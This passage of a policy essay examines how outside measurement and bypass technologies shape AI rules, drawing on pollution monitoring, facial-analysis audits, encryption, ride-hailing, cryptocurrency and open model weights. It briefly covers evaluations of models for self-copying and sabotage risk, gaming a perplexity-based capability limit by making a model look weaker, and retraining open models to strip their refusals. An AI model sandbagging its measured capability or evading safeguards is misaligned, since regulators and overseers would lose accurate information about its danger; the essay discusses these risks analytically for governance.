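Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Corporate Europe Observatory could count the Commission's meetings only because the Commission registers them. But most of the interviewees who discussed transparency doubted it would be enough to restrain industry, and one thought publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Disclosure would at least let journalists ask about the dinners another interviewee had attended, which stretched the limits on gifts as far as possible.

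Conflict-of-interest rules are better suited to the revolving door between government and AI companies. A government could make officials wait before joining a company they had regulated, and could keep new recruits from working on matters involving their former employers. It would lose less expertise under these rules than under a ban on hiring from industry, which would exclude many of the people able to test a frontier model. But one interviewee said that government ethics offices, which have to apply the rules, often don't know enough about the AI industry to recognise a conflict. Training those offices might therefore help more than adding another rule.

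Independent funding is meant to protect the academics and auditors officials rely on. Transluce discloses its donors but relies on donations from AI company employees, which shows how hard independence can be. Public money and public computing would help. A shared computing resource could be worth having even if Mittelsteadt is right that it would do little for competition. Interviewees said that academics who depend on companies for computing tend to do research that is useful to those companies.

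Technical expertise in government protects against the widest range of ways industry can influence policy, because an official who can test a claim is harder to mislead, whether the claim comes from a lobbyist, an academic or a former colleague. Wei and colleagues propose funding agencies such as NIST properly and making government careers more attractive through better pay and training. Officials also need a legal right to the information required to test claims, and the US testing centre lacks that right.

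Better technical staff also won't fix the blind spots that worry Mittelsteadt. He points to a State Department program that assigns diplomats to study a technology for several years and counts that work toward promotion. Other agencies could do the same for economists and lawyers. They would need to join before anyone drafts a rule, because by the time a proposal reaches public comment, someone has usually decided what problem it should solve.

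## Do measurement tools built outside government change the rules?

An official who wants to check a company's claim needs a tool to measure it, and people outside government often build the first one. Jacob Steinhardt believes that such tools drive governance, and that falling costs do too. To credit a tool with a policy change, one would want to know that the tool came first, that a rule or someone's behaviour then changed, and that nothing else at the time explains the change. The last is the hardest to establish, because new laws also follow scandals, elections and campaigns.

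Nobody has managed a clean test for AI. Researchers have come much closer with pollution, partly because monitors reached some places before others.

### Methane leaks seen from space

Steinhardt's first example is satellites that trace methane leaks. He writes that major leaks now get repaired within days of detection, and that the EU later required satellite-verified standards for fuel imports. The satellites did come first, but he overstates what followed.

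The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched a satellite alert system in 2023. Its analysts look for large methane plumes and notify governments and companies. In June, UNEP (2026) reported that it had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries and that only 13% of alerts get a response. A response means that someone investigated and sent information back, so some of the leaks that got a response may not have been fixed. Ten countries had reached a response rate of 80%.

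By November UNEP had confirmed fixes at 46 sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). This is more progress than a comparison with the 5,000 alerts suggests, because one site can trigger many alerts and some sites leak very large amounts. UNEP compares the climate benefit to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. One repair, in Algeria, ended a leak that had lasted for decades. But repair within days is far from normal. The International Energy Agency's guidance for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, allows 30 days for handling the most urgent leaks and describes its timelines as ambitious.

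The methane figures also cast doubt on the idea that lower costs are enough. UNEP says operators can often stop these leaks with simple fixes at little or no cost. Leaks have also become easier to find, since AI lets UNEP's analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). The response rate rose from 1% to 12% in a year, according to Energi Media's *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly*, but it has hardly moved since. The IEA advises giving officials clear legal authority to make operators respond.

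The EU's methane law doesn't require satellite verification. The European Commission's *Implementation solutions for the import requirements of Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2025) explains that importers must show that their suppliers measure and report methane to a standard equivalent to the EU's, but that the law doesn't specify what kind of evidence they must use. Satellites may still contribute through a global monitoring tool and a rapid-reaction mechanism for very large leaks, which EUbusiness lists among the law's first steps. Industry and producer countries strongly opposed the import requirements, according to CEPS's *The Methane Regulation has been postponed*. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in November 2026 to delay the main requirements from 2027 to 2029, though the deal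 still needs formal approval.

The United States had a rule closer to what Steinhardt describes. Its "super emitter" programme requires companies to act when outsiders using remote sensing report a suspected leak. The Trump administration delayed the programme and now plans to propose scrapping it, according to Reuters' *US will rescind policy targeting oil and gas industry methane leaks* (2026). The satellites will keep measuring, as Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* points out, but federal officials may no longer act on the data.

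### Who controls the air monitor?

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly air-quality readings, and other American missions followed. *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) estimated the effect on the host cities using satellite data from 466 cities in 136 countries, 50 of which had embassy monitors, according to CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*. Fine-particle pollution fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre after a monitor arrived. This meant an estimated 303 fewer premature deaths a year for the median city, according to AIChE's *Real-Time Air Quality Monitoring Linked to Drop in Pollution* (2022).

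A government built these monitors, but it had no authority over the air they measured, so they are a fair test of outside measurement. Local officials couldn't tamper with the satellite data. However, the cities were not chosen at random, and other events could have cleaned the air. *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities* describes how China expanded its own monitoring after a severe smog in January 2013, five years after the embassy began taking readings.

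The embassy programme also depended on a single owner, the United States, which suspended public access to the data in March 2025. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a journal then withdrew its acceptance of their study of Indian cities because nobody could check the raw numbers. According to *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, the monitoring also stopped.

China's own monitors give better evidence on why measurement works. Local officials used to be able to tamper with the readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the central government automated each station, and found that reported levels of coarser particles immediately rose by 35%. They rose because the old readings had been too low, particularly in poorer and more polluted places.

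Axbard and Deng (2020), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied 177 cities that got their first national monitors in 2015. Firms within 10 kilometres of a monitor became 60% more likely to face enforcement than firms elsewhere in the same city. Each additional monitor increased a city's enforcement by about 20% and reduced its pollution by about 3%. Axbard and Deng could separate the effect of additional monitors from other causes fairly well because central rules based on population and area determined how many monitors each city received.

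The monitors seem to have worked only where the mayor was still eligible for promotion. Beijing judged mayors partly on pollution targets, and the monitors let it see which mayors were missing them. Axbard and Deng found little sign that citizens became more aware of pollution, so pressure from Beijing probably explains the result better than public pressure does.

Mayors who wanted promotion also had a reason to corrupt the monitors. In 2016 the central government handed the air-monitoring stations to six private firms to stop local interference. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that cities then began giving other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The chance that a city had awarded such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%, and it rose only where leaders were young enough to be promoted. After a contract, the stations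 reported cleaner air but satellites detected no change, and officials became less strict with nearby polluters. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the contracts cancelled between 65% and 130% of the improvement from the handover.

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% actually did. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

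These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Both groups had the same instruments and legal limits. Because the researchers changed several things at once, they couldn't say which mattered most. Gujarat's regulator, a partner in the experiment, adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015. Outside researchers therefore changed a rule, with help from a regulator that had wanted to know the answer.

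A Chinese nonprofit has also influenced officials without any formal power, by rating how well local governments obeyed national orders to disclose information about pollution. Researchers randomly selected 25 of 50 governments for the rating, and these became more compliant, according to China Development Brief's *Study finds that monitoring of local governments by NGOs improves compliance*. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank AI companies, but the comparison is limited because the Chinese officials' superiors had already ordered them to disclose.

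### Facial-analysis audits

*Gender Shades* (2018) is an early example in AI of a published score that led companies to fix their products. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women from their paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

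| Company | 2017 audit | 2018 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

In 2018, Amazon and Kairos were about as bad as the other three companies had been a year earlier. If the whole industry had been getting better, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too, so public embarrassment probably caused much of the other three's improvement. This isn't proof, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they might have started out even worse.

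The effect on rules is harder to trace. In 2019 NIST published its own tests of 189 face recognition algorithms and found large differences between demographic groups. In 2020 Washington State passed a law that requires companies selling facial recognition to its public agencies to let outsiders test the software for accuracy and bias. Auditors would want this requirement, but Microsoft had also lobbied for the law, and one of its employees, State Senator Joe Nguyen, sponsored it.

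San Francisco went further, banning its police from using facial recognition in 2019. In June 2020, IBM left the market, while Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to police. The audits gave campaigners a memorable statistic, but the companies acted within weeks of George Floyd's murder, which probably mattered more. The audits were most effective at getting companies to fix the errors they measured, but a more accurate system doesn't satisfy someone who objects to police surveillance.

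### Scoring companies on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is closer to the league tables Steinhardt wants. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere score AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how much computing power they used.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
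| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode and partners) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) |

The rise in 2024 came at least partly from new disclosure. The researchers invited developers to submit reports, and developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 questions each. It's hard to think of another reason for companies to publish those particular facts at that moment. Scores later fell, partly because the researchers asked tougher questions and included secretive companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The researchers think the biggest developers do just well enough to avoid embarrassment and see little benefit in doing better.

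Lawmakers were already interested in transparency when the index appeared. The European Parliament had voted for disclosure duties on these models in June 2023, four months before the first edition. Two members of Congress introduced a transparency bill that December, but it didn't pass.

The index's strongest link to a law is Rishi Bommasani, who led the index and was also a lead writer of the California report behind SB 53's disclosure requirements. The index gave him more evidence and probably more standing, but it might have remained an academic exercise if Governor Newsom had not requested the report. Bommasani's example is relevant to anyone choosing between building a measure and advising officials, because he did both.

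### How company safety frameworks became law

The safety framework is the clearest case of a tool built outside government entering AI law. METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea that a developer should say in advance which dangerous capabilities would trigger stronger protections. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks.

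The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, asked developers of the most advanced models to write safety frameworks and send them to the AI Office. SB 53 made publishing a framework compulsory in California, and the RAISE Act did the same in New York. The voluntary practice came first and the legal duty closely resembles it, which is consistent with the practice having shaped the law.

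Governments also had a part in this. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Legislators might well have required some kind of safety plan anyway, since factories that handle dangerous chemicals have had to write them for decades. Companies also had reason to prefer writing safety plans to undergoing the audits dropped from SB 53, because they had already done most of the work on the plans.

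Lower compliance costs probably helped SB 53 pass, as Steinhardt would predict, because the largest companies could comply by continuing what they were already doing. That also limits what the law achieves. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators a format, and SB 53 created a legal duty where there had been only a promise that a developer could quietly drop. But the developer still makes the hardest decision, which is what level of danger is too high.

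### Outside evaluators and company access

Government testing also has roots outside government. In early 2023, months before Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, ARC Evals examined versions of GPT-4 and Claude for signs that they could copy themselves or gather resources. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had founded the organisation where ARC Evals began, became head of AI safety at the American institute. ARC Evals, now called METR, works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its research as feeding directly into government risk tracking.

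Governments could have started testing AI models without METR. ChatGPT had alarmed politicians, and security agencies had long hired people to attack their own systems. METR probably contributed more to methods and staff than to the decision to test.

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows that an outside evaluator can find a lot but may be able to publish little of it. In March, METR (2026) released a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, after reading a version without the public redactions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another report, on the risks of automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the survey framed its questions. METR's *Updated Review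 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it hadn't published. METR didn't review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

Anthropic then gave METR access to internal data. On November 5, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up.

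That reason may be a good one, but legislators and rival researchers still can't check one of the most important measurements of AI progress. They have to trust METR, which uses developers' models for free and depends on them for access that Anthropic is not obliged to grant again. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic does count in its favour.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have made the announcement without the assessment. The timing suggests some influence, but Anthropic had the underlying data before METR did, and it said it had based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

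### The dispute over perplexity

Some developers now want to measure AI capability to limit it. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

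Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to compute, and developers already use it when training models.

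On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models by doing more of it.

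A developer facing a limit on capability would also have a reason to game the measure by making its model look weaker, whereas a carmaker wants a good score on a fuel economy test. Making a model worse at predicting text is easy, and a developer could do so with little effect on the model's useful skills. Kaplan's objections are strong enough that perplexity shouldn't be the only measure, although it might work as one of several.

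Both companies build the models that a limit would restrain, and each could prefer a measure that suits its own methods. Anthropic published numbers, which makes the argument easier to judge. But an agreed measure would be more convincing if someone else ran the tests, on text and tasks the developers hadn't seen.

### When measurement led to change

Measurement worked best when someone with power over the measured party already wanted results. Beijing controlled mayors' careers, and Gujarat had pollution limits and a regulator that wanted honest audits. UNEP can tell a government about a leak but can't make anyone fix it, and most of its alerts go unanswered. These cases partly support the advocates who blame a lack of political will, but China's mayors already had pollution targets and enforced the rules harder after the monitors arrived.

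Public scores have sometimes changed companies' behavior without government backing. Microsoft and IBM had a specific fault to correct, reputations to protect, and a fix that didn't threaten their business. Scoring well on the transparency index required more of companies, including disclosing details of training data that could expose them to lawsuits or help their rivals, and the index's effect faded. A public ranking of flattering or deceptive chatbots would probably influence companies at first, since no company wants to defend a chatbot that lies, but it would have less influence if users turned out to enjoy the flattery.

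The other condition is that the measured party must not control the measurement. In China, cities found a way to influence the firms running the instruments, even after the instruments improved. AI developers have more control than a Chinese mayor had, because they decide who sees a model, what data the evaluator gets and what the public may read.

The Gujarat experiment matters for policymakers who want private organisations to check AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies, which could compete on cost and methods, to certify developers. Developers that opted in would get protection from some lawsuits. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from lowering their standards to win business. These would be necessary because a developer free to choose the most lenient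 certifier would be in much the same position as a factory in Gujarat before the experiment. A government could instead collect a fee from every developer, assign the auditor itself and recheck some of the results. Illinois would be a sensible place to try this because it already requires independent audits.

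## Does technology built to bypass government change the rules?

The builders of methane satellites and AI evaluations needed someone in power to act on their results. Some technologists want to avoid that wait by creating an alternative that people can use straight away, and they expect institutions to adapt to it or lose relevance.

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to a firm, organisation or country that has gone wrong. People can leave, which he called exit, or speak up and try to fix it, which he called voice. He thought Americans had an unusual faith in exit because the country's settlers had left Europe instead of staying to fight its rulers.

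Hirschman warned that exit can weaken voice, because a firm loses its most effective critics when the customers who care most about quality go elsewhere. But exit can also strengthen voice. In a 1993 essay, *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, he described how mass emigration and street demonstrations together brought down East Germany's communist government.

People can't escape some problems by changing which technology they use. A person who distrusts a messaging service can switch to another, but switching chatbots won't protect her from a virus that somebody else designed with AI.

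### From cypherpunks to defensive acceleration

The classic argument for using software to bypass government comes from the cypherpunks, a group of programmers and cryptographers formed in the early 1990s. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, co-founder Eric Hughes (1993) argued that people should not expect governments and companies to grant them privacy out of kindness, because both gain from using people's information. "Cypherpunks write code," he wrote, and they would give it away worldwide. He reasoned that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system, and that laws against cryptography stop at the border.

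The founders' politics varied. Tim May was close to anarchism, while Hughes wrote that privacy has to be part of a social contract, because it extends only as far as other people cooperate. An encrypted message is useless if the recipient can't decrypt it. Some in the movement are still uneasy about relying on software alone. Bitcoin Magazine's *Cypherpunks (Don't Just) Write Code* argues that cypherpunks have to do more than write code to change the world.

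Lessig (2000), a Harvard law professor, thought it dangerous to believe that code guarantees freedom. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he agreed that the early internet was hard to regulate because its protocols didn't reveal who was sending data or what it contained. But people had written those protocols and others could add to them, and companies were already building ways to identify users. One design might let someone prove that she was over 18 without giving her name, while another would reveal everything on her certificate. Lessig expected programmers to leave privacy out if neither customers nor the law demanded it, so keeping government away would leave the choice to private interests.

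Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, applies some of the cypherpunks' ideas to AI. He introduced "d/acc", usually read as defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he says builders should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that don't give central authorities more power. Whoever was in charge, secure software, air filters, quick vaccines and better tools for checking claims would make it harder for a hostile AI to do harm by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people.

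Buterin distrusts dependence on any single centre of power, whether a state, a company or an army, because the danger often comes from the centre itself. He doesn't reject government, but he points out that safety laws usually exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

The criticism he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who told him that superintelligence might arrive before anyone could build all these defences. In response, he supported some regulation, starting with legal liability for people who use AI to cause harm and for companies that develop or offer the models. He would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

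If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that shuts them down unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

This is an odd end point for a philosophy of decentralisation, since any one of the three bodies could halt the industry, even by accident. If each body independently missed its deadline one week in 100, the chance of at least one shutdown a year would be about 79%, unless the design allowed a grace period. Builders also couldn't introduce the scheme by themselves, because it would take a law or an agreement to make chipmakers take part, so the most developed version of this view for AI depends on governments in an emergency.

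### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996 the United States classed encryption tools as munitions and limited how strong exported tools could be. Manufacturers often sold the same weaker version at home and abroad, so the export rules weakened domestic encryption too.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls strongly, but federal agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key and release it to police who had a court order. This arrangement is known as key escrow.

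Phil Zimmermann had already released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program with no key for the government. He had sped up its development because of possible legislation, including language from then-Senator Joe Biden saying that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. Zimmermann said he would share PGP only with Americans, but it soon spread around the world. Customs opened an investigation in 1993, which prosecutors dropped in 1996 without giving a reason.

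PGP made key escrow much less useful, because anyone with something to hide could avoid Clipper. To make the policy work, the government would probably have had to restrict PGP as well, as the FBI wanted.

Some technologists challenged the export rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, sued for the right to publish it. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Clinton moved civilian encryption to a different set of export rules, and Patel ruled against those too, but the government got her order put on hold while it appealed. Phil Karn sued for the right to export a disk containing source code from a cryptography book that had already sold more than 1,500 copies abroad, but a judge dismissed his case. The courts had not settled the dispute over the export rules when the government gave up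 on key escrow.

Outside the courts, companies, privacy groups and technical experts campaigned together. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, credit this coalition with much of the victory. They write that the computer scientist Matt Blaze finished off the Clipper chip in 1994 by finding a flaw in it, though officials kept trying to introduce key escrow in software. In September 1999 the White House announced it would lift almost all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products.

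Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, reach a narrower conclusion. They argue that key escrow failed because industry warned it would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad. Roughly 25 years after the events, they requested 55 interviews with people involved in the dispute. Only about a dozen agreed, and some of them had reputations to protect. Kehl and her co-authors also had a stake, since they worked for an institute that was campaigning for strong encryption.

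The technology and the lobbying seem to have depended on each other. Companies could say that export controls cost them sales for no benefit because foreigners could already get strong encryption, and free programs like PGP helped make this true. But PGP protected only people willing to learn it, and it never became common in ordinary email. Banks and shops needed strong encryption in legal products. In 2016, WhatsApp could turn on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people without breaking export law.

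The victory isn't permanent either. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the government reportedly demanded access to customers' data. People can still encrypt files themselves, but most rely on a company that a government can identify and pressure.

### Ride-hailing

In 2012 Lyft and Sidecar began letting drivers in San Francisco carry passengers in their own cars without taxi licences, and Uber soon did the same. California's transport regulator fined the three companies $20,000 each that November. Ten months later it created a new legal category for them, with requirements for insurance and background checks. Within about five years nearly every state had passed a ride-hailing law.

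The app made it easy to match drivers with passengers, and by the time officials responded, many voters were using it. This gave the companies a large group of people who would notice immediately if the government won, which most lobbyists lack. Uber also used technology to avoid enforcement. Its Greyball software showed fake cars to people the company suspected of being inspectors.

The companies still needed ordinary politics to win. In Austin, Texas, they spent more than $8 million on a 2016 referendum to avoid fingerprint checks for drivers, lost, and left the city. They returned a year later after the state legislature overrode Austin's rules. In 2020, ride-hailing and delivery companies spent over $200 million on a successful California ballot measure to avoid treating drivers as employees.

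The same app did much worse in parts of Europe. A German court banned Uber's service using unlicensed drivers in 2015, and Uber left Denmark in 2017 over a law requiring fare meters and seat sensors. The EU's highest court then ruled that Uber was a transport company, which left member states free to regulate it as one. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen compared Uber's arrival in the United States, Germany and Sweden and found that it led to different disputes and coalitions in each country. The results should have been more alike if the technology had been decisive.

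Ride-hailing is also a poor model for most technologists. Uber could afford years of losses, fines and legal fees because investors had given it billions of dollars. A volunteer who publishes a free program has no such budget and usually no user base to mobilise.

### Cryptocurrency

Hughes wanted electronic money that people could use anonymously. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, partly achieved this. It lets people hold and send money without a bank, but anyone can see the transactions. Thousands of computers keep copies of the records, so there is no head office to close. When China banned cryptocurrency mining and trading in 2021, many miners moved abroad and the network kept running.

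Most people, however, buy cryptocurrency from companies such as Coinbase, which have offices and bank accounts. Governments can make these companies check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. This is close to what Lessig predicted, because a system that is hard to regulate gained a more convenient layer that is easy to regulate.

Tornado Cash is a tougher test of Hughes's claim. It mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace it, and some of its code, which runs on Ethereum, can't be changed. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022, saying that criminals used it to launder money. The code kept running, and in 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no authority to sanction the unchangeable parts. But governments could still prosecute the developers. A Dutch court sentenced one to more than five years in prison, and an American jury convicted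 another of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

The industry's biggest legal gains came through courts and elections. A lawsuit by the investment firm Grayscale led American regulators in January 2024 to approve funds that hold bitcoin. That year the super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a prominent critic of cryptocurrency, who lost his bid for re-election. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created a legal framework for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value.

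That law requires issuers to check for money laundering and to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. It gave companies legal recognition, but it also gave the government a form of control that the cypherpunks had wanted to make impossible. The technology created a wealthy industry, which then used its political voice to get rules it could accept.

### The projects people forget

These three histories are famous partly because the technology survived. Anyone choosing whether to build an alternative should also consider the ones that didn't.

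| Project | What it offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCash | Private electronic payments | It went bankrupt in 1998 |
| Napster | Free music from other users' computers | It closed its service in 2001 after record companies sued |
| e-gold | Online payments backed by gold | It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2008 |
| Liberty Reserve | Online payments with few identity checks | American authorities shut it down in 2013 |
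| Aereo | Broadcast television over the internet | It lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and went bankrupt |

A design that satisfies the wording of a rule may still fail in court. Aereo designed its system around copyright law, assigning each viewer a tiny antenna so that it could claim to be renting out equipment rather than broadcasting. The Supreme Court decided that Aereo was doing much the same thing as a cable company and ruled against it.

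Four of the five ran into legal trouble, and each of those four had a company that a court or prosecutor could act against. DigiCash failed because too few banks and customers wanted it. That is probably the most common outcome, and this table understates it because historians rarely write about projects that nobody used.

A technology can survive without changing the rules. After Napster closed, people shared music through BitTorrent, which needs no central company. Courts never stopped it, but copyright law didn't become more permissive. With encryption and ride-hailing, large businesses and many ordinary customers wanted the law to change. File sharing had millions of users, but a rich industry opposed it.

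### Open model weights

AI developers create a similar situation when they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then download, run and alter the model. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, a regulator can tell the developer to watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off. The developer can't do any of this with copies on other people's machines. Users can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

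Legislators have had to take this into account. California's vetoed SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, and open-source developers objected that they couldn't. Scott Wiener narrowed the duty to copies that the developer still controlled. Buterin thought the bill didn't threaten open source anyway, because its cost thresholds excluded nearly all open models at the time, but he complained that the thresholds would soon be out of date. By early 2025 DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

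The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some technical documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with computing power above a set threshold. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw such a model, European businesses would probably stop offering it, but nobody could recall the copies already on private computers. The power to inspect an open model before publication therefore matters much more than the power to withdraw it afterwards.

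US administrations of both parties have so far avoided restricting the publication of model weights. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency under Biden recommended monitoring the risks of open weights but not yet restricting their release. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish. His June 2026 order on frontier models left the decision to publish with developers.

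#### Does openness spread power?

The case for open weights is strongest for people who depend on a foreign company or government. After the US ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, a Brazilian hospital whose records system used that model would have had to find another model quickly. If the hospital had been running an open model on its own computers, the US government couldn't have cut it off. Outside researchers also benefit because they can test an open model without asking its developer.

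Open models spread less power than they appear to. People who download a model still need chips to run it, and they depend on its developer for a better one next year. Developers also have commercial reasons for the policies they support. Platformer observed that Mark Zuckerberg's proposals for AI policy closely fit Meta's interests. Keeping export controls on advanced chips would help Meta's open models compete with Chinese ones, and legal protection for distillation would let Meta train its models on the output of competitors' models.

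#### Losing a point of control

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them next year if the model proves safe, but it can't take back published weights if someone finds that the model is good at breaking into hospital computers. Even a small chance of serious misuse therefore gives a developer some reason to wait.

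How much waiting improves safety depends on how well the safeguards work. If a model refuses as rarely as those in Scale AI's chemistry test did, publishing it might not add much danger on questions like the ones tested. But the developer of a closed model could strengthen its refusals the next day and check the logs to see who had been asking.

Buterin expected the most powerful models to stay closed, and so far they mostly have. This leaves some time between when a closed model acquires a dangerous skill and when anyone can download a model that has it. If the gap is six months and testers report the skill promptly, software companies have about that long to fix the weaknesses it exploits. If the developer keeps the finding to itself, defenders may learn about it at the same time as attackers. Governments that decide not to restrict open models therefore have more reason to insist on early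 testing of closed ones.

They could also regulate what people need to use a model. Large-scale AI still takes many chips, which are easier to count than copies of a file. Buterin's emergency brake depends on this, but he warns that whatever runs only on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. He relies on the defences themselves for longer-lasting protection, and some of those, such as screening every order for synthetic DNA, also need a law.
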